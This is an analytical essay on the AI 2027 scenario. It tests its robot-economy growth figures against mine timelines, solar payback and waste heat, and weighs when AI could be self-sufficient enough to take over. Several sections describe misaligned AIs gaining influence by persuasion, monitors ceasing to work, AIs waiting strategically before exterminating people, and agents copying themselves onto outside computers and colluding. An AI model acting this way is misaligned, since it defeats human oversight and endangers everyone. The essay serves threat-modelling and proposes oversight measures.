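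But unlike a factory, a mine has to be where the ore is, so a government can't choose its location. The United States produces only about 4% of the world's copper. Chile, Congo and Peru together produce almost half, and the rules of an American zone don't apply there. Local people can also stop a project that their government wants. Ecuador licensed the Loma Larga gold mine in June 2025 and revoked the licence four months later after protests. At Resolution, the ore is a kilometre underground, so construction will be slow even with every permit.

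If superintelligent managers cut these times by a factor of five, as AI 2027 assumes for factory conversion, an average working mine would take 2.8 years and the quickest about 14 months. Work that began in mid-2028 would produce ore between autumn 2029 and spring 2031. That would be soon enough for a robot economy that needs its own mines in 2032, but too late to supply much of the growth that AI 2027 describes for 2029.

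### How fast solar power can copy itself

A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate as much energy as its makers used. For modern silicon panels, estimates range from about half a year in very sunny places to a year and a half in cloudy ones. If E is the payback time and a solar-powered economy puts a share f of its energy into making more panels, its energy supply doubles every

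ln 2 × E / f

If a solar panel takes one year to generate the energy used to make it, an economy that used all its energy to make panels would double its energy supply in 8.3 months. If it used a quarter of its energy for panels and the rest for mines, factories, robots and computers, doubling would take 2.8 years. To double in 7.6 months with the same quarter, it would need panels that generate the energy used to make them in under three months.

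Published payback times may also be too short for this purpose. They usually count each unit of solar electricity as a replacement for about three units of fuel energy, because power plants lose most of the energy in the fuel they burn. An economy that had stopped burning fuel wouldn't get that benefit, although its electric furnaces might use less energy than the fuel-burning ones they replaced.

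Coal and gas plants could power the panel factories at first, so solar capacity could grow faster than the formula allows while it is still small. Better panels would help for longer. Most of the energy used to make silicon panels goes into purifying silicon and making glass and frames, and a thin film on a cheap backing needs much less of all three. An alga that doubles every 12 hours recovers the energy used to grow it in well under a day, so physics allows far shorter payback times than silicon panels achieve. Energy payback therefore limits how fast today's solar technology can grow, and the growth in AI 2027 would require something much better by 2029.

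### Sunlight and waste heat

People use energy at a rate of about 20 TW, and about 90,000 TW of sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. To turn 1% of that light into electricity, panels with an efficiency of 20% would have to cover 5% of the planet, an area slightly larger than North America. The number of doublings from today's energy use would be

log₂(900 / 20) ≈ 5.5

Using 10% of the sunlight would allow 8.8 doublings, or about 450-fold growth, but the panels would have to cover half the planet. Forethought estimates that the number of robots could grow far more, about a billionfold, before they run short of solar energy. The estimates differ because Forethought starts from today's tiny robot population, while the 8.8 doublings start from the energy use of the whole economy, which is already large.

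Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels add heat that the Earth's surface would not otherwise receive. At 100 times present energy use, or 2,000 TW, this heat would come to about 4 watts per square metre of the planet, roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Scientists expect that to raise temperatures by around 3°C in the long run. An economy that ran on fusion would reach this point after its energy use had doubled 6.6 times, so fusion would not allow much more growth on Earth than sunlight would.

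Solar panels add less heat, and how much they add depends on what they cover. The ocean already absorbs most of the light that falls on it, so floating panels would change little. Fresh snow reflects about 80% of sunlight and a dark panel less than 10%, so AI 2027's plan to cover the icecaps with solar panels would warm the planet and melt the ice under the panels. By 2035 the AIs in the race ending have moved much of their industry into space, where Earth's limits don't apply.

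### Could the robot economy fill the oceans by early 2030?

The race ending allows the robot economy about 14 months, from the end of 2028 to early 2030, to fill its special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. At one doubling every 7.6 months, that much growth multiplies the economy by

2^(14/7.6) ≈ 3.6

This could easily fill the original zones. If they were 40% full at the end of 2028, they would be full by late 2029, when the scenario describes them as overcrowded.

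Solar panels for the robot economy would cover only a small fraction of the ocean by early 2030. Panels with an efficiency of 20% would generate about 35 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. If the robot economy drew 30 GW at the end of 2028, it would draw about 108 GW in early 2030, and its panels would cover 3,100 square kilometres, somewhat more than Luxembourg. Even if it drew as much power at the end of 2028 as the whole world uses today, and grew at the same rate, its panels would cover less than 0.6% of the ocean.

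AI 2027 doesn't specify how much of the ocean "large parts" means. The table gives the doubling time the robot economy would need to cover 1% or 10% of the ocean with solar panels in 14 months.

| Power use at the end of 2028 | To cover 1% of the ocean | To cover 10% of the ocean |
|---|---|---|
| 30 GW | 5 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 20 TW (the whole world today) | 5 months | 10 weeks |

Starting from 30 GW, the economy would have to double about every month. Even if it used all its energy to make solar panels, it could double in five weeks only if each panel generated the energy used to make it in about seven weeks, four to 11 times faster than today's panels do. It would also have to add mines, mills and ships at the same pace, and the quickest new mines would have been producing for only a few months.

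The robots might not need to cover the water so densely. Floating factories a kilometre apart could make a stretch of ocean look full while covering very little of it, and fast-growing algae could cover the rest if the AIs had invented them by then. In either case, the passage would describe how far the robots had spread rather than how much they could produce. If it does mean industry on that scale, a robot economy that started at 30 GW and doubled every 7.6 months would cover 1% of the ocean in the summer of 2036 and 10% in the autumn of 2038.

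The final expansion over prairies and icecaps takes about three months, between early and mid-2030. At the same growth rate, the economy would grow by less than a third in that time. Those months are autumn and early winter in Antarctica, which has most of the world's ice, so solar panels there would generate almost nothing until the sun returned in spring.

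## Robot self-sufficiency as the condition for AI takeover

In *AI 2027*'s race ending, the AIs run a growing robot economy for more than a year before they kill nearly everyone in mid-2030. They are misaligned, meaning they have goals their makers didn't intend, but at first they can't survive without the people who run power plants, mines and chip factories. According to the scenario's official summary, the AIs turn on humanity once they have enough robots. If they do depend on people until then, the speed of robot production limits how soon they could kill everyone and still survive.

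### Robots in the two endings

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup at the end of 2027, but people could probably still switch it off. It therefore gains influence through good advice, lobbying and favours. During 2028, human workers build its factories under its direction. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate what looks like a peace deal, which replaces them both with a joint successor, Consensus-1, that inherits their goals and has no rival.

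By then everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity. Consensus-1 still waits, because gaining more power makes success more certain and people trust it more with every week without an attack. It finally acts because it has run out of room and wants the land that people occupy.

The mid-2030 date thus depends on when the AI can do without people and when it needs their land. At the scenario's growth rate, land wouldn't run short until the late 2030s, but the robots needed to replace people could still be ready by about 2030. If output reached a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and then doubled every year, factories would make about 32 million by mid-2030. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. That is similar to the number of robots, but many of the scenario's robots are drones or vehicles, and its AIs would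 need far more chips and power than today's.

In the slowdown ending, the same kinds of robots arrive earlier and serve people. The superintelligence obeys a committee of company leaders and government officials, who release it to the public, and prosperity follows. China's AI is misaligned, but it is weaker and agrees to cooperate in return for resources in deep space. A robot economy therefore makes extinction possible without making it likely. It could also let a human dictator rule without needing other people. The AI 2027 summary warns that a small group with loyal superintelligences could stay in power while ignoring the law, the public and its former allies.

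### The argument from self-sufficiency

The argument that robots limit the date of extinction has three steps:

1. An AI that wants to survive won't kill everyone until it can do without human labour.
2. It can't do without human labour until it has a robot economy.
3. Extinction therefore can't come before the robot economy.

In January 2026, Cotra defined a "self-sufficient" AI population in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as one that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died, using the chips, power plants, factories and robots it already had. Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair the power grid and replace worn-out machines. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and build data centres and power stations. Eventually they would also need substitutes for scarce materials, and protection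 from their own pollution and from solar storms.

This definition depends on what people have built as well as what AIs know how to do. An AI that understood power plants perfectly would still not meet it if people did all the maintenance and no robots were on site. Cotra expects AI companies and their suppliers to build what is missing within a couple of years of AIs becoming capable enough, because automation would make production faster and cheaper.

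The claim that an AI wouldn't kill everyone before robots could keep it running assumes that it cares about surviving and understands its own situation. An AI could overestimate its robots, or strike early because people were about to shut it down. It could also kill nearly everyone but spare a few thousand people to do the work that robots couldn't. The argument therefore applies only to a competent AI deliberately killing every last person.

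AIs might also become self-sufficient without a large robot economy. Cotra thinks superintelligent AIs might skip ordinary robots by directing laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she finds it hard to give this a very low probability. No such machine exists, and figures for humanoid production don't help predict when one might.

An AI also wouldn't have to replace the whole human economy before attacking, because if people died, it could use the buildings, vehicles and power stations they left behind. If it had 100,000 robots, needed 100 million, and could double the number every year, it would need ten years. If half its chips failed every five years and it couldn't replace them, it would still have a quarter of them at the end. But robots can double their numbers only if they can make every part of a robot, so the AI would need a complete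 supply chain, even if it was small. Counting robots could therefore be misleading, because a million robots that couldn't make bearings would be less useful to the AI than 100,000 that could make everything.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes degrees of independence. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce anything at all without people. No major industry has reached it. Farms have excellent machines, but their output would still fall to zero if nobody worked there. At "parity", losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only makes the computer play worse.

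For the industries that make and power AI, adequacy is roughly the same as bare self-sufficiency. An AI that killed everyone at that point would suffer a large setback. If its output fell by 99% and then doubled every year, it would need 6.6 years to recover. An AI under no threat would therefore have good reason to wait, as Consensus-1 does. Cotra expects that by the time AI production reaches supremacy, every country will rely on an automated military, and that AIs could easily take over if they wanted to.

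In Epoch AI's plausible range, humanoid output reaches 5 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030. If output then doubled every year, the stock of humanoids would pass 30 million in 2032 or 2033. If bare self-sufficiency took about that many, it would come two or three years after the extinction in AI 2027. However, the number of robots required is so uncertain that this estimate is better treated as an illustration than as evidence of a safe period.

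### Losing control before the robots exist

December 2027 is probably the last month in which people in the AI 2027 story have a plausible chance of controlling their future. They lose that chance two and a half years before they die, and before the new robot factories exist. By mid-2028 officials nearly always accept Agent-5's recommendations, and the systems meant to monitor it no longer work. The AI Futures Project thinks this part of the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

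Cotra also thinks AIs could take over and stay in control while they still needed people for important physical work. Human rulers have always depended on other people's labour, so dependence alone doesn't prevent domination. Workers could refuse to cooperate, but they would have to realize what was happening and organize without the AIs stopping them. In the story, the workers are earning very high salaries and have little reason to suspect anything.

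A slow robot industry could thus postpone extinction without giving people more time to prevent it, unless they still controlled the AI during those years or could regain control. Regaining control would be easier if the AI depended on human workers. The crew of a power station might refuse to keep supplying a rogue AI once the public had turned against it, whereas a fully automated station could keep running.

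### How far away is self-sufficient AI?

Cotra debated this question in Asterisk with Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics. She thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, and possibly much sooner. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about the physical world. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AIs had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubts they would have adequate bodies. Like Brooks, he thinks robot hands are far behind human ones at handling objects. Cotra suspects the AI controlling robots is a bigger problem than their hardware, as she believes it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

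Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots could do most jobs even with crude hands, though people might have to redesign machines with bigger knobs. A robot economy could make these changes more easily than a company that sells robots to existing factories, because it would design the machines and the robots together. The difficulty of building dexterous hands is therefore a better argument for a delay of several years than for one of 50 years.

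Lee's point about repair is harder to answer. A human body heals small injuries and can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying. Lee once visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunch, and concluded that such robots would soon be everywhere. They needed no major hardware breakthrough, yet six years later they still weren't everywhere, though the company was much bigger. He suspects that maintenance, reliability and thin profits held them back.

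Durability matters as much as output for the number of robots at work. If output is constant and robots are discarded when they break,

working robots = yearly output × average working life in years

If factories built a million robots a month and each robot lasted a week on average, only about 230,000 would be working at any time. That number would be 12 million if they lasted a year, and 60 million if they lasted five years. Repair would make robots last much longer, since a worn-out elbow doesn't ruin the rest of the robot, but robots would have to do the repairs themselves. AI 2027's production figures don't show how long its robots last.

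Self-sufficient AIs would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know how to deal with the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that very capable AIs could learn the rest by reading and experimenting. Lee questions how valuable it would be, since factories have already automated most routine work and wouldn't necessarily run faster without people. Cotra answers that chipmakers can't keep up with demand, so anything that helps them open new factories will be profitable.

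AI 2027 implies another answer to this problem. An AI that directs workers through phones and glasses could record what they do and learn from it. In two years it might collect much of the unwritten knowledge in the factories it managed. It would learn less about suppliers outside the special economic zones, including the chip factories in Taiwan.

Lee's last objection is that the remaining human tasks are scattered. Loggers, miners and people who crawl under buildings to connect cables do work that robots can't yet do reliably. Robots might do 99% of the work at a Chilean mine, but people would still have to do the rest. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many such tasks at once, much as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time. The AIs could also abandon tasks that only serve people, such as connecting houses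 to the internet, but they would still need the mine if its copper went into their power lines.

Lee has good reasons to expect delays, but his median seems too late if AIs become as capable as he allows. Since he puts only 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and mass production, a median of 50 years implies roughly 30 to 40 years before the prototype exists. For most of that time, AIs at least as good as human engineers could be working on the prototype, whereas his examples come from companies with human engineers and limited money. Cotra's forecast requires almost every part of a very long supply chain to be automated within a decade, and no major industry can yet run without people. Her date is possible if superintelligence arrives in the next few years, but production figures for humanoids are far from enough to establish it.

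### AIs that direct human workers

An AI might be able to rely on people who followed instructions long before it was self-sufficient. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population that a thousand unskilled workers could sustain, wearing head cameras and taking instructions through earpieces. Lee agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thought it would take tens of millions of workers, not a thousand, and hoped people wouldn't tolerate it.

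Cotra was imagining millions of robots as well, with people doing only the odd jobs around them. Lee still thought a few thousand people would be far from enough, because the jobs are in so many places. He wasn't sure whether the right number was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

If 30 million people sustain AI today, machines would have to take over more than 99.99% of their work before AIs could get by with a thousand people, even if the industry stayed its current size. If machines took over 99%, the AIs would still need 300,000 people, or three million if the industry also grew tenfold.

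The number of workers matters because an AI could threaten or bribe a thousand people much more easily than a million. A million workers would have families, unions and governments, and some would probably notice that something was wrong. But in AI 2027, the AIs don't need to coerce anyone in 2028 because workers move to the zones by choice, so a large human workforce is a safeguard only while the workers can find out what they are working for.

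### Buterin's case for defence

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, questions whether a superintelligence could eliminate humanity as easily as the scenario describes. He objects that the story's leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the story also has cures for most diseases by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install air filters and sensors in people's buildings.

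He estimates that cleaner air, immediate warnings to infected people and better immunity could together reduce the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20. He also expects computer security to favour defenders eventually, because software developers could use AI to find flaws before releasing their code. People could use their own loyal AIs to resist persuasion.

These defences might deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose, by making its attack likely to fail at least partly. Buterin doesn't claim that they would guarantee victory. The deterrent would be strongest before the AI was self-sufficient, because it would still need people to run its power plants, and the survivors of an attack could refuse. His plan also requires local police and armed forces that the leading AI doesn't control, computer systems that it can't disable all at once, and people who still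 want to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that nobody in the race ending has a loyal AI to help with defense. OpenBrain wrongly believes that it has solved alignment, and its Chinese rival's AI is also misaligned. He imagines the two leading projects absorbing or crushing their competitors, so that almost all new technology comes from misaligned AIs. These AIs could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them. Even if France protected its power grid from hacking, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the American and Chinese zones.

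Kokotajlo accepted that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in AI 2027, and that there would be more time to build defences if superintelligence arrived later. He also shared Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant AI. But he challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario that explains who builds the defensive AIs and when. The challenge is fair, because Buterin assumes that someone has a trustworthy AI almost as good as the leader's, and in the race ending nobody does.

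The speed of the robot build-up matters more if such a rival exists. Kokotajlo feared that a defender six months behind would lose, but Forethought's Tom Davidson replied that six months is short compared with the years needed to build physical infrastructure. If both sides' robot forces doubled every year, a six-month lead would give the leader about 41% more robots. If they doubled every five weeks, as robot output does in the slowdown ending's early ramp, the same lead would give the leader 37 times as many. Buterin's proposal is therefore much more promising in a slow industrial explosion.

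Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, warned that several misaligned AIs might join forces against people and divide the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't make a deal with people instead and expose the others. People can offer enforceable rights through their legal systems, while AIs plotting to break the law would have to trust each other. Finnveden supported trying to make such deals but doubted that people would offer enough.

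### Does Christiano's warning require robots?

In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By his definition, AIs "call the shots" in a takeover, and even a president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

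The definition does not include robots or extinction. Christiano thinks it is reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, perhaps because the environment became uninhabitable. But his definition would still apply if everyone survived, because people would have lost the ability to govern themselves.

In an interview (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next 12 months closer to 10% than to 1%. He said it would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. He gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace.

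*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) gives an example of a takeover that starts with software. A group of AI agents gains control of the company that made them and copies itself onto outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government. None of this requires robot factories, although the AIs would still need people to maintain the computers and power supplies.

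The last step does require physical force, or control over people who have it. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that rogue AIs could overthrow governments by military means. He quotes Cotra's view that governments and armed forces might by then depend fully on AI systems, which would allow the AIs to seize power. If she is right, the AIs could use existing weapons and soldiers. Steckler's doubts are therefore a better objection to Christiano's three-year warning than a shortage of humanoid robots.

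Christiano's three-year period ends in November 2029, and most estimates based on today's industry put a robot economy later than that. He could be right about takeover even if Lee is right that self-sufficient AI is decades away. In that case, AIs would govern a world that still needed human workers, and would have a reason to keep many of them alive.

### What governments could watch

A government could start by finding out how many people AI depends on. Cotra wants a detailed map of the supply chain, covering the people, machines and power plants that sustain a given number of AIs. Officials could survey chip factories, power stations and mines every year and record which jobs still need people. If the number of people needed fell from tens of millions to a few hundred thousand, that would be a serious warning, even if there were few humanoid robots.

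Surveys might miss when machines become able to manage alone, because companies have little reason to test this by sending all their staff home. Governments could pay for trials at selected plants, with people ready to step in. If a power station ran for a day without staff, the next trial could last a month and include repairs. Engineers would learn which failures still needed a person.

Robot statistics would also help if they covered more than sales. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easily they can be repaired. A rapid increase in humanoids would persuade him that self-sufficiency was closer, even if the robots weren't very good. He thinks specialized machines will leave an essential 1% of the work to people, so slow growth in humanoids would reassure him. Cotra would count any kind of automation in the AI supply chain, and would also like a graph of how quickly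 robot hands are improving. She wonders whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. A government could fund an attempt, which would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost.

Inspectors could look for robot factories that make their own spare parts and machine tools, since these would bring a closed supply chain much closer. They could also investigate unexplained purchases of robots, chips or generators. Cotra suggests watching for such steps even with today's models, because an AI attempting a takeover would probably try to depend less on people.

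None of these measurements would distinguish AI 2027's two endings, because both have millions of robots. To tell them apart, a government would need to know whether it could still overrule its AIs. It could record how often officials reject the AIs' advice, and it could have officials practise working without them. In the race ending, officials come to find working without Agent-5 as disabling as working without a laptop. If a ministry couldn't function without its AI during a week-long drill, that dependence would be a problem long before robots built their first factory.
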